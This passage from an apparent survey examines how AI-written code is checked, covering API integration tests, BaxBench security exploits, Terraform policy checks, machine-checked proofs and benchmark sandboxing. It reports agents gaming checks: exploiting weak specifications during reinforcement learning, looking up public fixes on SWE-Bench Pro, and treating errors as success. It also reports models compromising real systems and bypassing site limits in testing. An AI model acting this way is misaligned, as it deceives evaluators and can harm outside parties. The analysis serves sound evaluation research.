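Stripe's benchmark is closer to ordinary programming. In *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, Liang and Ho describe 11 coding environments in which agents could search Stripe's documentation, run code and use a browser. Automated tests ran the finished software, and some also checked which records it had created in Stripe's test system. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that involved both a server and a web page. This is far above the WAPIIBench scores, but Liang and Ho don't report results without documentation, so it isn't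 clear how much the documentation helped. Four tasks is also a very small sample, and Stripe has an interest in showing that its API is easy to use.

The agents still made mistakes that a check against an OpenAPI document wouldn't catch. When upgrading a program to a new version of Stripe's software, some tested the result with a customer ID that didn't exist and took the resulting error as proof that the endpoint worked. A more successful agent created realistic test data first.

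Agents may also fail to look for newer options. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, they consistently recommend PaymentIntents, an unnecessarily complex way to build a payment system, even though Stripe now offers more modern ones. Stripe blames outdated training data.

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieving documentation alone did not produce the most correct code from models using software libraries. A fuller system, which also repeatedly revised the code, cut library-related errors by up to 54.6%, but some programs still failed after the last permitted revision.

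## Specification checks on servers and cloud configurations

In the experiments on web API calls, the service already existed, and its OpenAPI document defined which requests were allowed. When a model writes the service itself, the OpenAPI document specifies what the model must build. Tests can send requests to the finished server and compare its replies with the document. But a server can pass all of these tests and still be unsafe, because attackers can often do damage with requests that the document allows.

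### Attacking a running server

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests models on writing complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on the operator's machines. It has 28 scenarios, each with an OpenAPI document and a short description. A model has to build each one in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for servers) across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

The benchmark described in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) starts each server in an isolated environment and sends it ordinary requests to test its functionality. It then runs exploits, which are scripted attacks. Both use the server's endpoints, so the same tests work for every framework and don't depend on the names of internal functions. The exploits can also inspect the server's files, database and resource use.

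Imagine that the room-booking service lets customers download receipts through `GET /receipts`, with the file's name as a text parameter. A model might write this with FastAPI, a Python framework:

```python
@app.get("/receipts")
def receipt(file: str):
    return FileResponse("receipts/" + file)
```

Code that returns customers' receipts can pass a functional test and still have a flaw called path traversal. A customer who asks for `march.pdf` gets the right receipt, so the test passes. But `../` in a file path means the folder above, so the request `GET /receipts?file=../secret.txt` returns a file from outside the receipts folder. An OpenAPI validator would accept this request because `../secret.txt` is valid text.

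An exploit can prove that the flaw exists by writing a long random string into `secret.txt` before sending the request. If the reply contains the string, the server must have leaked the file.

A server that survives the attack may still be unsafe. Another model might try to fix the flaw by deleting every `../` from the file name, which would stop this request. But an attacker could ask for `....//secret.txt` instead. Deleting the `../` in the middle leaves `../secret.txt`, and the server leaks the file. A benchmark that tried only the simpler attack would wrongly pass this server. The share of servers that survive the exploits is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure.

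When BaxBench came out, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working servers in 62% of tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working servers.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a more recent run on the 28 scenarios, using only FastAPI. Without a security reminder, 26 of the servers worked, and 17 of those also withstood the exploits. This result isn't directly comparable with the 62%, because models do worse with less popular frameworks. With a reminder written to match the benchmark's exploits, 27 servers worked, and 23 of those withstood the exploits. A developer wouldn't normally know which exploits to expect, so the second result is closer to a best case.

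Low scores on BaxBench may also be partly due to its format. *SecPI* (2026) notes that some reasoning models did very badly on it despite being good at writing code, and suggests that they weren't used to building a whole server from an OpenAPI document in one answer. The researchers first trained their models on 6,776 similar tasks so they could measure the effect of their security training.

### Generating scenarios and exploits

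Security experts wrote BaxBench's tests and exploits by hand, which took about three hours per scenario. Von Arx and colleagues automated most of this work with AutoBaxBuilder. It uses GPT-5 to invent a scenario and write its OpenAPI document, then has four models write servers for the scenario.

GPT-5 also writes the functional tests. When a server fails one, either the server or the test could be wrong. GPT-5 first repairs the servers using their error logs, without seeing the test code, so that it can't adapt them to a faulty test. It then compares the results across all the servers to decide whether to change the test or the server code. The system discards the scenario if no server passes all the final tests.

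For each exploit, the system needs a vulnerable server and a secure one that are otherwise similar. It creates the pair by taking an existing server and either adding or repairing the flaw. In the receipts example, the exploit would have to obtain the random string from the original server and fail to obtain it from the repaired one. This rules out an exploit that reports every server as vulnerable, but the repaired server may still have flaws that the exploit doesn't test for.

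Von Arx and colleagues compared the automatic tests with the experts' tests on BaxBench's own scenarios. They report that the automatic tests matched or outperformed the experts' and lowered the upper limit on the share of servers that could be secure. Some servers that had passed the experts' exploits were therefore insecure.

They then generated 40 new scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Each took less than two hours and cost less than $4 to generate, and a person then spent about 15 minutes checking it. The hardest scenarios challenged even the best models they tested. One of those models, GPT-5, had also written the tests. Maninger and colleagues avoided this overlap in WAPIIBench by leaving Gemini out of their comparison.

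### Working code and secure code

In a July 2026 study, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organization, tested newer models on changes to large open-source projects. The security company Checkmarx initiated and funded the study. According to *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx's page about the report, The Weather Report had full control over the design and conclusions. Checkmarx sells tools for finding security flaws, so it benefits from results that show a need for them.

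The main results come from SusVibes, a benchmark with 200 tasks. Each task asks for a feature that once contained a real vulnerability, which the project's developers later fixed. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* describes an agent that rebuilt a feature of Starlette, a Python web framework, and reintroduced a path traversal flaw.

The study tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Their code worked in 83% to 95% of tasks, but it both worked and avoided the targeted flaw in only 24% to 36%. The report's page describes the 24% to 36% range as a share of the working code, but *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as a share of all answers, which is how SusVibes originally reported its scores.

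Checkmarx argues that AI-written code is becoming less safe because the gap between the two scores has widened. But the gap can widen even if working code is more likely to be secure. In the original SusVibes results presented by Zhao, the best agent at writing working code succeeded in 57% of tasks, and its code was also secure in 11.8%. The table compares it with an invented newer agent:

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Gap | Share of working code with the flaw |
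|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original best | 57% | 11.8% | 45 points | 79% |
| Invented newer agent | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 67% |

The newer agent produces secure code more than twice as often, and its working answers are less likely to be flawed. But it also produces more answers that work but are flawed, 60 per 100 tasks, up from 45. Checkmarx is concerned that people will use more flawed code because more of it works.

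*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 single-function tasks. The study tested 32 models from seven families, with 100 answers per task. Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest generation wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest.

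Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were both working and secure 66% of the time on CWEval, compared with at most 36% on SusVibes. The SusVibes tasks involve much larger programs, and Checkmarx acknowledges that the benchmark selects features whose natural implementation is the flawed one. The July figures probably overstate how often these flaws appear in ordinary code.

Newer models have also regressed in some ways. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that several of the newest models write code that treats a user's search text as a pattern, whereas older models used a plain text search. An attacker can overload the server by submitting a pattern that takes a very long time to process.

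Security also depends on the software library that a model uses. In tasks that required checking a signed token, 73% of the working Go answers were vulnerable, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer specifies an algorithm, so almost every Python answer included this protection.

In the July study, general advice to write secure code raised the score by only one to eight points. The score reached 43% to 49% when agents listed possible threats before writing the code, and 47% to 56% with a security review afterwards. In some failures, the agent had listed the right defense but left it out of the code.

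### Checking a cloud configuration

Companies also use code to set up the machines, storage and networks they rent from cloud providers, a practice called infrastructure as code. In Terraform, a popular tool for this, a programmer describes the desired result, and Terraform works out which resources to create or change.

IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, has 458 Terraform tasks for Amazon's cloud, AWS. It checks an answer in several stages without creating anything. An invented request to "create a storage bucket that keeps old versions of its files" shows how this works. A bucket is a container for files, and a model might answer:

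```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "photos" {
  bucket = "holiday-photos-2027"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "photos" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.photos.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

The command `terraform init` downloads the AWS provider, a plug-in that defines the available resources and their arguments. `terraform validate` then checks the code's syntax and names against those definitions. Next, `terraform plan` calculates what Terraform would do, in this case create a bucket and turn on versioning for it.

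A valid plan may still not do what the user asked. IaC-Eval therefore checks it against a policy, a set of rules written for each task in a language called Rego. A program called Open Policy Agent applies the rules. A simple policy for this request could be:

```rego
package bucket
import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
  some r in input.planned_values.root_module.resources
  r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_versioning"
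  r.values.versioning_configuration[0].status == "Enabled"
}
```

The policy accepts any plan with versioning enabled. Here is how some variations on the answer would fare:

| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Writes `state` instead of `status` | Fails validation because the argument doesn't exist |
| Also uploads a picture but refers to a missing file | Fails planning |
| Sets `status` to `"Suspended"` | Produces a valid plan but fails the policy |
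| Uses the code above | Passes |

The answer with `"Suspended"` is valid but incorrect. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this kind of error. GPT-4o was asked for a serverless cluster, whose machines Amazon manages, but it wrote valid code for an ordinary cluster.

### Results by stage

GPT-4 solved only 19.36% of the Terraform tasks in IaC-Eval in 2024. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the model's 86.6% on the Python tasks in EvalPlus. Terraform was clearly harder for GPT-4, but the IaC-Eval score alone doesn't show whether the model wrote invalid code or misunderstood the requests.

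Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, counted the failures at each stage on an updated set of 186 tasks. Each model had one attempt, without access to documentation:

| Model | Passed | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 26 (14.0%) | 144 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (41.4%) | 76 | 15 | 18 |
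| GPT-5.4 | 116 (62.4%) | 28 | 14 | 28 |

GPT-5.4 failed more policy checks than GPT-4o, but only because more of its answers reached that stage. Both models failed about 19% of the policy checks they reached. GPT-5.4's advantage therefore came almost entirely from writing valid code more often, not from following the user's request more closely.

GPT-4o reached 70.4% when it could look up documentation, and 84.4% when it was also given the checkers' errors and up to three retries. Fourteen of its remaining failures were at the policy stage, and 11 of those passed when Jouini added the policy's text to the prompt.

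The 11 policies required particular labels that the task didn't mention. In the bucket example, the label is `photos`, a name used only inside the code. A policy that required `example` would reject the answer even though the bucket would be the same. This fault affected about 6% of Jouini's tasks, and the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified has it too. Jouini traced the other three failures to faulty policies. Two were self-contradictory, and one checked for a value in the wrong place.

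### Outdated reference solutions

Nekrasov and colleagues ran IaC-Eval's own reference solutions and found that only 89% passed `terraform init` and 59% passed `terraform plan`. The solutions had syntax errors, missing files and outdated settings. Some faults may have been there from the start, but changes to the software can also break code that used to work.

Terraform plug-ins change regularly as cloud providers add and replace features. Before removing an argument, a plug-in's developers mark it as deprecated. Code that uses it still works but produces a warning. They remove the argument in a later major version, and the same code then fails. If a benchmark installs that version, any reference solution that uses the argument will fail until someone updates the solution.

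The policy checker can change too. IaC-Eval depended on a particular version of Open Policy Agent but didn't document which one. Nekrasov and colleagues still had failures after updating Open Policy Agent. For the 186-task version, Jouini rewrote the policies in a newer form of Rego and updated Terraform and its AWS plug-in.

Jouini also fixed policies that required values the plan couldn't contain. In the bucket example, AWS assigns the bucket's ID when it creates the bucket, so the plan marks the ID as unknown. A policy that checked the versioning setting for the right ID would reject a correct answer.

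Nekrasov and colleagues corrected 117 of the 458 policies, fixing errors in some and loosening others that were too strict. They also repaired the reference solutions and replaced AWS with LocalStack, a program that imitates most AWS services on a local computer. Researchers can now run the benchmark without an AWS account and without the risk of accidentally creating expensive resources.

Faulty policies probably don't explain most of GPT-4's failures, though they may have lowered its original score. On the repaired benchmark, GPT-4o still solved only 27.1% of tasks, and 62.9% of its answers failed before reaching the policy stage. Outdated knowledge explained few of these errors, since only 17 of the 326 unsupported arguments GPT-4o used had ever existed, and it apparently invented the rest.

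### What a valid plan leaves untested

The bucket plan doesn't show whether AWS would create the bucket. Ordinary bucket names must be unique across all customers, so the request will fail if someone else already uses `holiday-photos-2027`. Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, mention other obstacles, such as account limits and regions that lack capacity or certain machine types.

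A policy also checks only what its author thought to include. The invented policy would accept a bucket that anyone on the internet could read. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) notes that IaC-Eval and similar benchmarks do not establish whether valid configurations are secure. It therefore adds two security scanners, which look for known problems in the code but don't deploy it either.

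Benchmarks avoid deployment because it is slow and uses a lot of resources. Tarasova and colleagues at Amazon test changes to existing cloud projects by inspecting the templates that the code generates. Their best result was 34%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) focuses on whether templates can be deployed, but checks only syntax when it applies its method to IaC-Eval. With feedback on its errors, Claude 3.5 produced valid syntax for every task within seven attempts, but this is weak evidence of how many of the configurations would deploy.

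Khan and colleagues built a system that deploys configurations to LocalStack and temporary cloud accounts, then revises the configurations based on the errors. With GPT-5, it scored 74.02 on IaC-Eval, compared with 56.93 without deployment feedback. A successful deployment wouldn't fully test the bucket request. A full test would also require overwriting a file in the new bucket and checking that the old version could be recovered.

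## Benchmarks that require a machine-checked proof

An exploit or a cloud policy checks only the cases its author thought of. Some benchmarks are stricter and require the model to write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Software called a verifier then checks the proof. If the verifier accepts it, the model's program meets the specification for every permitted input.

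### How a proof covers every input

The specification has two main parts. The precondition states which inputs are permitted, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output. Here is a program that finds the largest number in a list, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
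  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list's length, `|a|`, must be more than zero. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that the answer is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

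The loop is the difficult part because it can run any number of times. The `invariant` lines state a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every round. Here, the invariant is that `m` comes from the list and is at least as large as each of the first `k` numbers. The verifier checks that this is true at the start, when `k` is 1 and `m` is the first number. It then checks that if the invariant is true before a round, it is also true afterward. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers the whole list and implies the postcondition. The verifier also checks that the loop ends.

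If the loop stopped one number too early, the program would still return 3 for the list `[3, 1, 2]`, so a unit test with that list would pass. The proof would fail because the invariant would no longer cover the last number.

### A sorting specification with a missing condition

A proof covers only what the specification states. This specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order:

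```dafny
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be out of order. This is a false pass, just like one caused by a weak unit test, even though the proof is valid. Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't be enough, since the program could return a list of zeros. The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers the same number of times:

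```dafny
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

With this line added, the verifier rejects the program, because an empty list is wrong for every input except an empty list.

Real specifications need the same condition. One HumanEval task is to sort only the numbers at every third position in a list. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification for this task. It requires the numbers at every third position to be in order, the others to stay where they are, and the whole output to be a permutation of the input.

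### Vericoding in three languages

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. Of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, 10,868 remained after quality checks. Verus is a verifier for the programming language Rust, and Lean is a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. Nine models each had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

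| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| 172 shared tasks, solved by at least one model | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |

The first row gives the main results, but the second is more relevant to anyone using just one model. Claude Opus 4.1 was best in Dafny, and GPT-5 was best in the other two languages. The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. At least one model solved 41.8% of those tasks.

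Dafny and Verus both use an automatic solver for most of the proof, so the model mainly has to supply loop invariants and other hints. Verus is harder partly because Rust's ordinary integers, unlike Dafny's, have a limited range, so a proof must show that no calculation goes outside it. Verus is also newer, so models' training data contains fewer examples of it.

In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worse mainly because most of their Lean training was on mathematics. They also note that a person writing a Lean proof can see what remains to be proved at every step, while the models got this information only five times per task.

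The mix of tasks also affects the scores. The last row of the table covers the 172 tasks that exist in all three languages. The languages rank in the same order, but Verus scores much closer to Dafny. These tasks were originally written in Verus, so its lower overall score may be partly due to poor translations of other tasks. Bursuc and colleagues report such translation problems.

### Results from 2026

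VeriContest, by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), has 1,006 problems from programming contests, with solutions in Rust and proofs in Verus. It tests each part of the work separately. These are the results for GPT-5.5, which did best of ten models on all four tasks:

| Task | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Write code from an English description | 97.51% |
| Write a specification from an English description | 57.16% |
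| Write a proof for given code and a given specification | 13.82% |
| Write all three from an English description | 6.76% |

The proofs are long, with a median of 94 lines compared with 33 for the code. But the scores are also low because the models had a single attempt, without the verifier feedback that people usually rely on to write such proofs. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% with one round of repairs based on error messages and 48.5% with ten. With ten independent attempts and no error messages, it proved only 20.5%.

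Agents that can run the verifier as often as they like do much better. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks based on HumanEval. The nine models in the 2025 vericoding study solved 13 of these tasks (8.1%) between them when given the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents that could check their proofs and search Lean's library of theorems. The best one wrote verified code for 92.3% of the tasks whose specifications were sound. Leaving out the faulty specifications explains little of this increase, because 13 tasks would still be about a sixth of the sound ones.

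Whole projects are harder. *Vero*, by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), has 43 Lean projects based on existing software, with 2,705 specifications in total. Given 90 minutes per project, an agent using GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. Ten projects weren't finished by any agent. The unproved specifications often depended on facts about the whole project that the agent hadn't worked out. The time limit probably held back some of the other agents, which were still writing proofs when it expired.

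In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. It then proved that the new code met every specification, but the new code was less efficient. The specifications had no speed requirements, so the proofs didn't cover speed.

By mid-2026, the best agents could verify most short programs when given a sound specification, but they were still unreliable on whole projects.

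### Faults in CLEVER's specifications

In CLEVER's full test, the model writes a specification from an English description without seeing the benchmark's, then proves that the two are equivalent. Next, it writes the program and proves that the program meets the benchmark's specification. If the benchmark's specification is wrong, a correct one will fail the equivalence proof.

In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found 16 CLEVER tasks whose postconditions are underspecified and so accept wrong outputs. They found 12 more in VERINA, a similar benchmark with 189 tasks. They illustrate how easily this can happen with a task that asks whether a list was in order before someone rotated it by moving numbers from one end to the other. A draft specification required only that the list have this property if the program answers "true". A program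 that always answers "false" satisfies this, because the specification never requires the answer "true".

Sosso and colleagues found many more faults, with 80 specifications, half of the benchmark, arguably wrong. Their agents reported every specification they considered wrong, and the researchers inspected the best agent's work. CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings. Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable interpretation, so a model could write a good specification that wasn't equivalent to the benchmark's.

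Under CLEVER's own rules, the best agents completed up to 59 of the 161 tasks, but they completed up to 96.2% of the tasks without these faults. The original study had reported one completed task out of 161, so agents have improved much more than the official score shows.

The equivalence test can also produce false passes. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two are logically equivalent, even if they describe different tasks.

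### Verified but nearly empty

*Spec-Harness*, by Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), covers the reverse task, in which a model writes a specification for an existing program. The researchers ran six language models with various prompts, along with two older tools, on short Java programs from two benchmarks. The verifier accepted 14,936 of the specifications, and the researchers scored all but two. Of those accepted, 22.7% had no postcondition and 5.6% came with code that the model had changed; 25.7% fell into at least one of these groups. In one set-up, all 255 accepted answers on one benchmark were the original programs with nothing added.

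Other specifications described only part of what the program does. One program swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. A model's specification for it required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it would allow `a` to become `Q`. It also excluded inputs such as `+`, which the program correctly leaves unchanged. The verifier still accepted the specification because the program satisfied it.

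A precondition can make a proof completely empty. Suppose we add this line to the sorting specification, including the permutation condition:

```dafny
  requires |input| < 0
```

No list has a negative length, so no input is permitted. The verifier checks that every permitted input gives a permitted output, which is automatically true when there are no permitted inputs. It would therefore accept any program, including the one that returns an empty list, however strong the postcondition is.

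This happened often with Houdini, an older tool that starts with many possible conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input in the test. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate in the study, at 94.2% on one benchmark, but only about 2% of its specifications for that benchmark were adequate by the researchers' standard.

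High acceptance rates can be just as misleading when a model writes the program too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's answers to HumanEval tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, only a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny still proved some useful properties, such as that the programs would finish, but not that their answers were right.

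Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires a proof that each program satisfies a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of those tests may be wrong, but the failures suggest that many of the specifications didn't match the tasks.

Weak specifications also cause problems when developers use verification to train a model. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for writing Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. Tan then removed weak tasks and let the models revise their answers, and the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and training methods differed,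 we can't tell from these figures how much of the first increase came from exploiting gaps.

### Testing the specification

Researchers have mostly responded by using execution again, this time to test the specification. A good postcondition should accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. For sorting `[2, 1, 2]`, it should accept `[1, 2, 2]` and reject `[]`, `[0, 0, 0]` and `[1, 2]`. The incomplete sorting specification would accept all four.

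For VeriContest, Xie and colleagues translated postconditions into ordinary Rust code and ran them on a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. They got many of these by mutation, making small changes to a correct program and recording the wrong outputs, and others by altering correct outputs directly. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One, for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if it isn't there, accepted −9 and −8. The translation worked for only 85% of the postconditions, so people had to review the rest.

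Feng and colleagues used property-based testing, in which a program generates many random values to find one that breaks a rule. Their rule was that only the expected output should satisfy the postcondition. They found 13 faults in VERINA in nine minutes, whereas using an AI prover to compare specifications took about eight hours. But the method assumes that each input has only one right output, and it can miss mistakes that the test cases don't reach. It missed three specifications from their own system that were wrong in unusual cases. In CLEVER, it found 18 faulty tasks, far fewer than the 80 specifications that Sosso and colleagues identified.

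The choice of test cases therefore matters. *Verus-SpecGym*, by Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), has 581 specification-writing tasks from the contest site Codeforces. It checks specifications against the site's official tests and "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed the official tests. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every check in 77.8% of tasks. A language model asked to judge the specifications was less reliable, missing 26% of the failures that execution caught.

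Proving that a specification gives the right verdict on each test case is stricter but much harder. Yang and colleagues tried this on HumanEval, with an average of 756 correct examples per task. The best model's own specifications passed in 28.05% of tasks. But even with expert-written specifications, the best model proved all the correct examples in only 30.49% of tasks. The 28.05% score is therefore weak evidence that the model's specifications were bad.

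Misu and colleagues test both parts of a specification. The precondition should accept valid inputs and reject inputs that make the program fail, and the postcondition should accept correct outputs and reject altered ones. They consider a specification adequate if its postcondition accepts at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejects at least three-quarters of the altered ones. By this standard, 35.6% of the specifications the verifier accepted were adequate. When two experienced Java programmers rated 100 specifications, their verdicts matched the automatic ones in 67 cases. Most disagreements involved preconditions that were too strict, which this standard doesn't check directly.

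These scores can also help a model improve its work. With access to the scores, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote adequate specifications for 75% of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on another, up from 25%. The final checks used examples the agent hadn't seen. Claude Code also improved, but the verifier accepted fewer of its specifications, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

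People still have to decide whether a specification describes the right task, and they make mistakes. Half of CLEVER's human-written specifications were arguably wrong. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in *Vero* by hand and also let agents submit proofs that no program could satisfy a given specification. These proofs exposed errors that the reviewers had missed, but they catch only specifications that are impossible to satisfy. They would not catch the incomplete sorting specification, because many programs satisfy it.

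## Sandboxes, live services and repeatable results

A verifier can check a proof without running the program, but unit tests, exploits and checks on API calls involve running code that nobody has reviewed. That code might delete files, send real messages or never stop. Researchers therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact. A good sandbox also prevents the model from seeing the answers and ensures that the same code gets the same verdict every time.

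### How a sandbox works

Many coding benchmarks use containers. A container runs a program with its own files and libraries, separately from everything else on the computer. It starts from an image, which is a saved copy of those files. A typical run looks like this:

1. The benchmark's software starts a new container from a fixed image and adds the task's files, but not the hidden tests.
2. The model writes and runs code in the container, within limits on memory, processor use, time and network access.
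3. When the model has finished, the software adds the hidden tests, runs them and saves the results outside the container.
4. The software deletes the container.

The time limit ends infinite loops, and the memory limit stops one program from crashing others on the same machine. The network limit works best as an allow-list, which blocks every address except those the task needs. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that use online tools, runs each tool's software in a container with such a list. The software can write only to certain folders, and the containers restart between tasks.

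Restarting matters because one run can affect the result of the next. Suppose two models have to book room 12 through the invented booking service. If the first model's booking is still in the database, the second model will get an error for a correct request.

Evaluators also need to check that the isolation works. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes a security test in which a model couldn't reach its fictional target and compromised a real company's application instead. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026)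 reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Looking up the answer

Another reason to restrict access in benchmarks built from old bugs is that the fixes are already public. A copy of a project often includes its full history, which may contain the fix, and an agent with web access can look for the fix on GitHub.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a June 2026 study by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

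Cursor then repeated the benchmark with stricter isolation. It removed each project's history before the run and restored it only for grading. It also blocked all network access except to sites that supply software packages.

| Model | Standard set-up | Strict set-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

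Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points (63%), but the model lost only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve them, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix without looking up the answer. The drop may overstate its reliance on known fixes, because the strict set-up also blocks ordinary documentation.

The strict score, too, reflects both skill and what the model remembers from training, which no sandbox can remove. If OpenAI's audit is right, a model could score at most 70% from sound tasks alone, and the strict score is 73.0%.

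An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer models look up answers much more often, but the OpenAI models in the study don't fit this pattern well. They lost at most 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, compared with 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The models also tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor promotes its own benchmark of private code as an alternative, so it has an interest in these results, although its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

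Sometimes the environment contains only a clue. One task involved a bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the container had a newer version of jq without the bug. The agent inferred that a fix existed and searched for it.

Other evaluators take similar precautions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a container with no network access and no project history from after the original issue. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a set-up that also hides that later history but blocks only GitHub's addresses, so an agent could still find copies of the answers elsewhere on the web. One agent in Cursor's study found a page that reproduced a benchmark's hidden tests and reference patch. The Center for AI Safety warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

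A benchmark of everyday work could reasonably allow web access, since a sensible programmer who found an existing fix would use it. Its score would then measure searching as well as programming, so evaluators need to report what access the model had.

### Four ways to handle a web service

Code that calls a web service is harder to isolate, because the service is outside the sandbox. Evaluators have four main options:

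| Design | Realism | Safety | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the request without sending it | Low, because the program gets no real reply | High | High |
| Replay a recorded reply | High for recorded calls, but other calls have no reply | High | High |
| Simulate a reply | Varies, and replies may contain invented facts | High | Medium, because the simulator can change |
| Call the live service | High | Low without test accounts and network limits | Low |

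WAPIIBench scores only the request, so it can simply capture requests, but this doesn't work for tasks in which one call depends on the reply to another.

ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, shows what can go wrong with live services. It uses thousands of web APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each API and recorded what happened:

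| Result | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Local parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| Unavailable for another reason | 3,848 | 23.4% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |

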